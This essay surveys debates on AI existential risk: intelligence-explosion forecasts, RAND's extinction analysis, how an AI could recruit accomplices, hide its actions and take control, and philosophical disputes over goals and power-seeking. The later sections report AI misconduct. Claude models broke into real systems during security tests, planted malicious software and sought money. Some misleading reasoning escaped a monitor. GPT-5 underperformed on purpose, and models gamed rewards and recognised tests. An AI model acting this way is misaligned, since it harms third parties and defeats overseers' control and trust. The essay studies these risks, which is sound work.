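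METR estimated the pace of improvement itself, which bears much more directly on the question than the number of tasks completed. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

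### From a doubled pace to an explosion

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress once might be the start of an intelligence explosion, though it is not an explosion by itself. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the removed evidence.

AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in all. If progress doubles to four units and computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so AI would have to triple the pace of research into methods. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

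Research into methods also needs labour and computing power, since researchers have to test their ideas. In the simple economic model Cotra uses, output rises with the square root of each. Tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten. By this reckoning, Anthropic's researchers do about ten days' labour each day. Anthropic employees, asked informally, put the figure at about 12.

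If better AI speeds up the researchers further, and they then build better AI sooner, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her model also makes an explosion harder, because research output grows only with the square root of labour when computing power for experiments stays the same. Doubling output again would therefore take four times as much labour, plus any extra needed because the ideas were harder to find.

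The crucial quantity is the time each doubling of ability takes compared with the one before. Better AI shortens it and harder problems lengthen it. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make a system about a thousand times as capable, and the time they take varies enormously:

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| a quarter less time than the last | 3.8 years |
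| the same time as the last | 10 years |
| a quarter more time than the last | 33 years |

These illustrative numbers show why the measurements settle so little. OpenAI's task figures and TasteVal's efficiency figures describe parts of the speed-up and leave out how much harder the next improvements will be. METR's estimate combines both effects, but it compares only one recent period with an earlier one. It would take several such periods to show whether the intervals were getting shorter.

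Sceptics expect them to get longer. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He published this in September, before METR's report, and warned that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Lambert, in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), also accepts that AI is improving itself but does not expect this to lead to a sudden take-off. In March he predicted a year or more of rapid progress, because coding assistants had made many once difficult problems approachable.

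Thorstad's objections apply to all of this, though some apply less strongly than they did. A doubled pace is evidence that AI can offset the growing difficulty of research for a while, but much weaker evidence that it can keep doing so through ten doublings.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts of when a superintelligence might arrive range from next year to later than anyone can usefully predict, partly because forecasters have different events in mind. Thorstad cites a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom published in 2016, in which leading AI researchers gave dates for human-level AI rather than superintelligence. The median respondent put the chance at 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but that goal is for a system that works under human supervision, not a superintelligence.

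Changing one number can move a forecast of superintelligence by more than a year. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI progress, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability that better choice of experiments alone would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that efficiency will keep doubling every three months and that their eight problems represent research at the leading companies.

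Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that METR's report puts progress several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, and that a simple extrapolation leaves less than a year before AI can fully improve itself, though he adds that the estimates might be wrong or bottlenecks might appear. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will occur, but expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way.

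The spread of forecasts matters more for planning than any single date. If Cotra's extrapolation proved right, a government that waited for forecasters to agree could have only months to prepare. If it prepared for 2027 and nothing happened until 2050, it would have spent money early, and some of its plans would be out of date.

### Why speed affects who dominates

Rapid progress gives a developer or its AI decisive power only if others cannot keep up. If two companies are three months apart and abilities double every year, the leader's system is about 19 percent more capable. If abilities double every month, the same three-month lead makes it eight times as capable. A fast intelligence explosion could therefore turn an ordinary commercial lead into the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom described.

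Competitors might close the gap by stealing the leader's methods or hiring its staff, or they might be only days behind and improving at the same rate. The leader might slow down out of caution, as Bostrom recommends. And an AI that was eight times as capable at research would still need time to turn its discoveries into machines, money or weapons. Thorstad complains that arguments for existential risk often skip this step. An argument that doesn't rely on an intelligence explosion, such as Carlsmith's, has to explain in detail how ordinary skills such as hacking or making money could give an AI permanent control over humanity.

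### RAND's attempt to describe extinction

In 2025 Michael Vermeer and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon at the American research organisation RAND examined whether an AI could physically destroy humanity. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could.

They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tested this on nuclear war, disease and climate change, and counted only the death of every human being as extinction. That standard is strict enough to exclude a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people, which would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

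The team concluded that nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. They considered disease a plausible extinction threat, though an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone. An AI could do so by deliberately heating the planet through other industrial means, but only if it arranged production on an enormous scale without international monitors stopping it.

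The team concluded from these cases that an AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt it as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and keep operating after human society had collapsed. They judged that an AI lacking any of the four abilities would fail. They found extinction very hard to bring about but could not rule it out, and thought someone might create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

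The study is useful because it breaks "the AI kills everyone" into tasks that people can make harder. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most dangerous greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety. He opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

Its main limitation is that the team could examine only threats that people already understand, and a superintelligence might find another. That objection is reasonable, but it can't add much to an estimate of the danger, since anyone could raise it against any analysis.

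### Losing control without dying out

Bostrom's scenario does not require everyone to die at the start. People who take over a country seldom kill most of its inhabitants. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. Similarly, an AI might only need to show that resistance was hopeless.

Extinction could then come later. An AI that already governed the world would not have to hide its actions or evade international monitors, and it could take as long as it liked. It would not need to aim for extinction, since people could die out as a side effect, as in the paperclip example. The RAND team's strict standard for extinction therefore makes their result less reassuring than it sounds. A catastrophe that left 800,000 people scattered across the world would not meet that standard, but the survivors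 could hardly compete with a superintelligence for control.

The Dutch example has limits too. German soldiers were already in the country, and an AI would likewise need machines of its own or people willing to enforce its orders. The occupation also ended after five years, because other countries were still fighting. An AI's control would be permanent only if no outside power could overthrow it.

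Vermeer's fourth requirement, the ability to carry on without people, applies differently to a takeover. An AI that relied on human workers to run power stations and chip factories would have to keep them alive, but it might still control them. The workers could refuse to work, as people under occupation sometimes have, so the AI's position would remain insecure until machines could do their jobs. Progress in robotics therefore affects both how permanent a takeover would be and whether people would survive it.

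### Whether an AI could get people to help

An AI would need human help until it had machines of its own, and persuasion is only one way to get that help. It could pay people who thought they were working for an ordinary company, or divide a plan into tasks that each looked harmless. It could also work openly with a government or a group that expected to benefit. Vermeer treats persuading people to help and hiding the AI's actions as one requirement, but they are separate problems, and hiding may be the harder one.

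If each knowing accomplice independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plan within a year, the chance that it stays secret for the year is about 90 percent with ten accomplices, about 37 percent with 100, and less than 1 percent with 500. An AI would therefore have strong reasons to use few accomplices, keep them ignorant, or act quickly. The RAND scenarios, which involve large industrial or military systems, seem to need many people, while stealing a copy of a model from a company's computers might need only one.

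Persuasion experiments can partly test whether an AI could recruit people to help it gain power. A chatbot that changes people's opinions or gets them to give money can influence willing participants over a short time, but it would be much harder to get an engineer to break security rules and keep quiet for months while colleagues and investigators ask questions. Average effects are also weak evidence of whether an AI could find the few disloyal employees it might need. A more informative experiment would give an AI weeks to recruit someone inside a simulated company. The recruit would have to break company rules, employees would earn a real reward for reporting the AI's approach, and security staff would be looking for recruitment attempts.

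### Observations that would change the estimates

Doubters such as Thorstad and Naam would have good reason to reconsider if METR repeated its study over the next year or two and found that the pace had doubled again while computing power grew no faster than before. The case for reconsidering would be stronger if TasteVal's final scores also grew faster, because that would mean AI was finding better results as well as reaching good ones sooner. It would also be stronger if agents decided which research projects were worth doing and completed projects lasting weeks without anyone stepping in.

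On the other side, Cotra's argument implies that AI must make researchers more and more productive just to keep progress at its new pace. If companies reported that researchers' productivity had risen from 10 to 30 times the old level while models improved no faster, harder problems and slower experiments would be offsetting the extra work, as Thorstad expects. A return to the 2024 pace despite much better AI would be even stronger evidence of this.

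The case for gradual correction would be stronger if faults that developers fixed in one generation of AI stayed fixed in the next, and if outside inspectors regularly found new faults before they caused harm. It would be weaker if developers learned of serious faults mainly from accidents, or if each new generation arrived before developers understood the previous one.

Evidence about whether an AI could gain decisive power would have to come from outside the research laboratories. If a stolen or escaped AI paid for its own computing power and evaded a determined search for months, that would show that a capable AI could become independent more easily than the RAND team's list suggests. Factories and power stations that ran for long periods without human workers would remove one of the main obstacles on that list. If companies and governments found and shut down stolen or escaped AIs within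 days, including in unannounced exercises, people would have more reason to think they could respond in time.

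## Whether advanced AI would act against its makers

An AI that could take control might never try. Bostrom gives philosophical reasons for expecting it to try, but some philosophers think he misuses the word "intelligence" or exaggerates how far different goals lead to the same behaviour. Others argue about what kind of goals training produces, and since 2026 their debate has included real cases of misconduct by AI systems.

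### Whether a clever machine would question its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both main claims in the usual argument: that a superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They object that the argument fails because the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses. The claim about control concerns general intelligence, the broad kind humans have but at a higher level, while the claim about goals, known as the orthogonality thesis, concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal.

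Müller and Cannon say the argument still fails if it keeps to one meaning of "intelligence". People have general intelligence and can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing and stop, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same. A machine with only instrumental intelligence may never become dangerous. AlphaGo plays Go superbly but has no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would first have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of that thought could not also think, "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

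The best reply comes from Olle Häggström, who later criticised Bostrom's paper on timing. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he agrees that a superintelligence could consider both thoughts. But it could only use its present goal to judge whether something else mattered more. If its goal is to make paperclips, it would decide whether to protect ecosystems instead by working out which choice leads to more paperclips, and so it would nearly always keep its goal.

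Häggström describes one exception, in which a machine whose goal is to produce paperclips meets a stronger machine that cares about ecosystems. The stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the weaker one adopts the ecosystem goal, and promises a mountain of paperclips if it does. The weaker machine then changes its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

This reply works for a machine with one fixed goal that governs all its choices. Häggström suggests that people revise their goals because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. An AI that learned from human writing might be confused in the same way, and might then revise its goals too. But that would not make it safe, because it could also abandon good goals. Müller and Cannon themselves see some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best.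 They do not advocate that view, but they think a superintelligence might be persuaded by the arguments. They also say that they could be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating.

### What random goals would lead to

The other philosophical dispute is about instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the idea on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about.

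Gallow first distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few try to become billionaires, because trying takes too much time and will probably fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would only delay the delivery.

Gallow then treats Sia's desires as a random draw that favours no outcome over any other. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring it enormous resources.

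When Sia makes a series of choices, it does lean towards options that lead to more choices. Suppose it can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of nine others on later days. If each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite, it will wait nine times out of ten.

Sia also leans towards keeping its desires. Suppose it could later choose either of two prizes if it kept its present desires, but would certainly choose the first if it changed them. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three possible outcomes, so if each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep them two times out of three. Gallow also finds that Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance.

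Gallow does not find a general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology. A preference for more choices can even work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices, so if Sia's desires are random, it will more often prefer to play. Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People who pick a number up to a billion choose 500 million more often than 456,034, but they seldom choose either.

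Even the claim that an advanced AI would tend to keep its goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper whose co-authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent can be perfectly good at choosing means to its goals without preserving those goals.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of Bostrom's claim. Tarsney defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and how reliably it can do so. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals will choose the first more often than not. If that position widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

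In real choices, one option rarely gives an agent more power whatever its goals are. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely, or make one of them three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest should rule out the bad one, which gives it a 100 percent chance of an outcome it likes, compared with 83 percent under the other option. An agent that likes only one outcome should make that one more likely, which gives it a 50 percent chance instead of 33 percent. Neither option gives more power in general, so nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

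Near-absolute power is different, because an agent that could bring about almost anything could achieve almost any goal. Tarsney expects most agents to find such power tempting unless they can already do very well without it or they would lose too much by trying to get it. The prediction is therefore strong for an AI with a good chance of dominating the world but weak for an AI that is one of many powers. A fast intelligence explosion would thus both give an AI the means to take control and make an attempt more attractive.

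Gallow and Tarsney differ partly because Gallow lets Sia care about its actions as well as their results. A machine that calculates pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to fight humanity. Tarsney's proofs leave out such preferences, but he suggests that an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Neither philosopher claims that the goals of real AI systems are random. Developers work hard to make some goals more likely than others. Gallow concludes that the danger needs more empirical study.

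A further objection is that misalignment may not be severe enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI would cause a catastrophe only if it cared so little about people that it would accept their permanent loss of control in order to gain power. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, but it wouldn't threaten anyone. Cappelen and colleagues similarly observe that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors. Defenders of Bostrom's scenario therefore need a reason to expect severe misalignment, and they look for one in how AI systems learn.

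### Evolution, upbringing and training

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training produces wants nobody could have predicted, just as evolution left people with a taste for ice cream. They think a mature AI is very unlikely to want what people want.

Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison between evolution and AI training. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain far less information than its brain and nothing that it learns during its life. Training directly adjusts all the connections in an AI's network. They instead compare training with learning in a human brain. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

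Barnett and colleagues are right that evolution had much cruder tools than AI developers have, but controlling every number in a network is not the same as controlling its goals. Training rewards what a system does, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour. Thorstad mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The researchers were training the network directly, as Barnett and colleagues describe, and it still learned a goal they had not intended.

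Thorstad replies that language models learn from nearly every area of human knowledge and are much less likely to make such a mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system will act. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical.

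The comparison with upbringing has weaknesses too. Children are born with social instincts, whereas an AI would have to acquire anything similar from its training. People also don't always live by what they learn. For example, medieval merchants grew up hearing that lending at interest was a sin, but some still charged it under another name.

Both sides also cite the misconduct of existing models. Yudkowsky and Soares list six examples of what they call "alien drives", including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, extreme flattery and antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human behaviours and that most chatbots rarely show them.

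These examples can't settle the matter. Any system that training had rewarded for passing tests or pleasing users would cheat and flatter as people do, however alien it was in other ways. Humanlike behaviour isn't necessarily reassuring either, since people have often seized power. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept AIs that are morally similar to those humans. Someone who wouldn't trust either with unlimited power can agree with that argument and still be worried.

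### Three reasons an AI might do harm

Suppose a company tells an AI to increase a shop's profits. A reckless system might fix prices with a competitor. A system that games its rewards might falsify the accounts to report profits the shop never made. A system with long-term goals of its own might seem to run the shop honestly for years while secretly setting money aside for those goals.

Only the system with its own long-term goals resembles the machine in a treacherous turn. A clear prohibition might stop the reckless system, and independent accountants might catch the one that cheats, but neither would help much against a system that was waiting for its chance.

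### What Claude models did on real networks

The most detailed evidence of recklessness comes from Anthropic. In July 2026, the company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. It later found a fourth incident, then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious.

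In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment. The four incidents involved four models and seven test runs. In each test, a model was asked to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. It was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all apparently belonging to security companies that inspect new software, and the model got into one company's database. It also looked for money to pay for a service it needed.

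Anthropic first thought that the models had mistaken the internet for part of the exercise. Mythos 5 had repeatedly said in its written reasoning that it was. But when researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79 percent of it probably came from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 percent of its steps. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

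The researchers also edited the record of the run at various points and let the model continue from there:

| What researchers added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the network was real | At one point it said the target might be real 88 percent of the time, up from 11, but went outside the exercise about as often as before |
| A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | It never uploaded the software by the original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
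| A reminder of the permitted targets, just before it acted | It stopped 90 percent of the time |
| The same reminder, three steps earlier | It stopped 40 percent of the time |

Mythos 5 could therefore follow a clear instruction, but its tendency to continue what it was already doing soon weakened the effect. Stronger hints of real harm changed its statements much more than its actions.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, and it attacked much less often when researchers added signs that it lacked permission. An internal research model concluded it was using a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually continued when researchers reran that part of the test.

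Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise to compare successive models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but 30 percent is still a high rate of severe misconduct. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but it did find some evidence that more alignment training reduces it. The tested models ran without some of the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

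Anthropic found no sign that any model had goals beyond its task, worked with other AI agents or tried to hide what it had done. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it also published the Mythos 5 record and agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. The setup error does not explain all of the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

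Mythos 5's only task was to find a secret, but it also searched for money, a small example of the resource-seeking Bostrom predicted. Unlike the machine he imagined, it left the evidence visible and mostly stopped when researchers told it clearly that the target was real.

However, the model was not entirely frank. When researchers asked whether it might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when they described the answer as a private note. Its written reasoning would also have led one of Anthropic's new automated monitors to conclude wrongly that nothing real was at stake. A model can therefore evade some kinds of supervision without planning to deceive anyone, by convincing itself that nothing real is at stake.

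### Evidence of cheating and of independent goals

Researchers have known for years that AI systems game their rewards. One agent, rewarded for leaving few dry tomato plants in view, put a bucket over its head. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a review that found strong evidence of reward gaming in many systems, growing evidence that goals can go wrong in new situations, and no clear case of fully intentional power-seeking. The suggested explanation for the lack of clear cases is that current systems are not sophisticated enough. That may be true, but we would also expect no clear cases if the theory that advanced AI will seek power were wrong.

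In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that GPT-5 sometimes did badly on purpose so that nobody would remove abilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals that testers put in its instructions strongly affected how deceptively it behaved, so these results are weak evidence that it had goals of its own.

Stronger evidence would be a model that, without prompting, behaved well in training only to stop its developers from changing its goals. OpenAI lists this kind of pretence among the threats that future models could pose as they become more aware of their situation. Of the tendencies on Bostrom's list, Gallow's analysis best supports goal protection. This tendency could be dangerous even in a well-intentioned model, which might protect mistaken goals if it had misunderstood its developers.

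The evidence therefore clearly shows recklessness and reward gaming, but not an AI secretly pursuing its own long-term goal. Recklessness could still be disastrous in a much more capable system, especially one that ignored signs of harm as Mythos 5 did. But a reckless system has less reason to hide than a scheming one, so people would have a better chance of noticing and correcting the problem.

### When models know they are being tested

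Nobody can be sure that models behave the same way outside tests. OpenAI reports that models appear to grow more aware of their situation as they become more capable, and that their awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

A model that can tell when it is being tested could seem much safer than it is. Suppose a model would misbehave in 30 percent of real situations of a certain kind. If it recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those, it will misbehave in only 3 percent of tests. A later version that recognised every test would get a perfect score without being any safer.

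Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because an attack on a simulated company hurts nobody. In Anthropic's replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have been more careful on a real network. But Mythos 5 had described the real internet as simulated too, so a model that treats its surroundings as simulated may still do real harm.

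Anthropic therefore does not know how well the fall from 80 to 30 percent predicts behaviour outside tests. Its earlier checks had not led it to expect misconduct as serious as that of Mythos 5, partly because it had never run a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. It has since added one. The original incidents are unusually informative because the outside systems were real, whatever the models believed. Developers could not repeat them under the same conditions without putting other people's systems at risk.

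## Whether the scenario can be tested

Some critics think Bostrom's scenario can't be refuted, because its defenders can treat an AI's bad behavior as a sign of hostile goals and its good behavior as a disguise.

### The charge

Barnett and colleagues direct the charge at Yudkowsky and Soares. They ask for a theory that people can check against present systems, though they agree it would be unreasonable to demand proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that nothing observable now would count against it.

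Barnett and colleagues also criticize how Yudkowsky and Soares have treated past evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about the dangers of AI long before language models appeared. Barnett and colleagues say the two foresaw neither those models nor how easily developers would make them friendly, yet have always maintained that the new evidence fits their theory. They suspect that the two either reinterpret their old claims or made claims vague enough to fit anything.

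Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. A poisoner would seem just as friendly as a kind co-worker, but nobody should take the suspicion seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar charge in June 2023, in an essay for his venture capital firm, a16z. He called the fear that AI will kill everyone unscientific and asked what hypothesis anyone could test, what would refute it, and how people would know they were entering a "danger zone". Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a related complaint about numerical estimates of the chance of doom.

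These critics confuse a claim with its defenders. A claim can be testable even if its best-known defenders have never proposed a test.

### Danaher's comparison with belief in God

Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway, makes a narrower version of the charge in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. Danaher is sympathetic to worries about AI and wants to repair the argument.

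He starts with an old argument against the existence of God. In its example, a deer burns to death in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow such suffering only if some greater good required it. None seems to, so God probably doesn't exist. Philosophers known as sceptical theists answer that God may have reasons no human could grasp, so people know too little to judge whether the suffering is pointless.

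Bostrom's critics propose keeping an AI in a closed environment, testing it many times, and releasing it only if it always behaves well. Bostrom answers that a hostile AI would also behave well until it no longer needed to, which he calls the treacherous turn. Danaher points out that Bostrom and the sceptical theists both argue that people can't infer how things are from how they seem, because a far greater mind may have plans that people can't follow.

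Bostrom suggests that an AI might fail difficult tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become. It might disguise its thoughts if its programmers examined its internal workings. It might even misbehave and let them shut it down, because it expected them to build a successor with a similar goal. Either passing or failing a test could therefore be part of a hostile plan.

### What believing this would do to inquiry

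Critics of sceptical theism argue that if any suffering may serve a greater good nobody can see, a believer who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree can't know whether helping would do good or harm. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn could cause a similar paralysis, though only in people's dealings with AI.

Testing would teach researchers nothing about safety. Even an AI that cured diseases wouldn't reassure anyone, since it might only be trying to win trust. Danaher adds that a dangerous AI might already exist. For example, IBM's Watson, which had appeared on a quiz show, might have been waiting for someone to install it in hospitals.

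Danaher draws two opposite conclusions and does not choose between them. The first is that the idea is absurd. The philosopher David Hume showed that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, but nobody plans for darkness, and engineers can likewise keep relying on careful tests. The second is that Bostrom is right about what a superintelligence could do, in which case people should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has begun to deceive them. Danaher wants both sides to say how likely a possibility must be before it deserves this much weight.

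The Watson example shows why the first conclusion is closer to the truth for simple systems. Nobody had to rely on Watson's good behaviour, because it lacked the abilities that a long deception requires. A deceiver must understand that people are testing it, plan many steps ahead and keep its story consistent. Researchers can measure these abilities separately, and they have more reason to suspect a system that has them.

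A system could hide such abilities only if it already had some of them. Bostrom describes a moment between an AI's first thought of deceiving people and its success in hiding that thought, and he fears that this moment would pass too quickly for anyone to notice. But developers can save copies of a model throughout training and study them later, so they would not have to catch the moment as it happened.

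### How much good behaviour should count

Danaher's problem looks different in numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI has a hidden hostile goal. With such a goal, it would behave well in 99 percent of tests. Without one, it would always behave well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of a hostile goal after one good result:

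(0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 1) = 9.9 percent

Out of 1,000 such AIs, 100 would be hostile and 99 of those would pass. All 900 harmless ones would pass too, so 99 of the 999 that passed would be hostile. A pass therefore lowers the researcher's estimate of the chance that an AI is hostile from 10 to 9.9 percent.

If hostile AIs have a 99 percent chance of passing a test, the value of many good results depends on what that figure means. It could mean that a hostile AI has a separate 1 percent chance of giving itself away in every test, in which case each pass adds a little evidence that an AI is safe. Or it could mean that 99 out of 100 hostile AIs deceive well enough never to slip, while the other one fails at once, in which case passes after the first add no evidence.

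| Tests passed, with no failures | Chance of a hostile goal if every test carries a separate 1% risk of a slip | Chance of a hostile goal if 99 in 100 hostile AIs never slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 9.9% |
| 500 | 0.07% | 9.9% |

If an AI hiding a hostile goal slips up at random, passing enough tests can make it very unlikely that the AI has such a goal. If deception is a skill that an AI either has or lacks, hundreds of further tests add no evidence. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Running 500 varied tests would be much more informative than repeating nearly the same test 500 times, because an AI that recognized the first version as a test would probably recognize all the others.

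An AI that hides a hostile goal poorly is much easier to rule out. If a hostile AI had a 50 percent chance of behaving well on each test, independent of the others, ten good results would lower the chance of a hostile goal from 10 percent to about 0.01 percent. This is a strong reason to test for hostile goals before AI systems become good at hiding them. However, the result applies only to the system tested, and its successor might acquire a different goal.

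A single slip can be much stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose a hostile AI would do something incriminating in about one test out of 100, and a harmless AI in one out of 10,000. If we initially put the chance that an AI has a hostile goal at 10 percent, catching it once would raise that to about 92 percent. Defenders of the scenario can therefore reasonably give more weight to one clear case of scheming than to thousands of polite conversations.

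Yudkowsky and Soares treat cheating and blackmail by AI models as just what their theory predicts, but call friendly behaviour noisy evidence, because developers trained the models to be friendly. Given that training, they have good reason to lower their estimate of the chance of a hostile goal only a little when a model is friendly. But they should still lower it, because if misconduct makes a hostile goal more likely, its absence must make one at least slightly less likely.

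Harmless AIs also make mistakes. If a harmless AI misbehaved in 2 percent of tests and a careful deceiver in only 1 percent, passing 100 tests in a row would raise the chance that an AI has a hostile goal from 10 to 23 percent. Researchers need to know how often harmless AIs fail before they can interpret a perfect record.

The cookie example depends mainly on the starting probability. Poisoners are so rare among co-workers that the chance of poison starts close to zero, and the cookies hardly change it. People have no comparable experience of superintelligent machines from which to estimate a starting probability. If an employer had dismissed everyone who didn't bring cookies, bringing them would be poor evidence of kindness, but it still wouldn't be evidence of poison. The treacherous turn can likewise explain away good behaviour, but the reason to expect a hostile goal in the first place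 has to come from the arguments about training and power.

### What people can test, and when

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule something out. A black swan would disprove "All swans are white", but nothing anyone could observe by a given date would disprove the claim that an AI will take control some day.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more definite claim, that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques like today's. If somebody built one and people were still alive decades later, that would be strong evidence against the claim. A defender might say that the machine was still waiting, but in a treacherous turn an AI waits only until it is strong enough to win. Yudkowsky and Soares could make the claim easier to test by saying how much longer a superintelligence might wait once it is that strong.

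Even a bet on such a claim would measure only how confident people are, and it is awkward to arrange because nobody can collect after a catastrophe. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, two readers discussed a bet in which the sceptic would pay the worried reader at once, and the worried reader would repay more in 2035 if the world had not changed beyond recognition. The sceptic expected other investments to nearly double by then and feared that the other reader might not pay, so he calculated that he would need about 2.6 times his money back.

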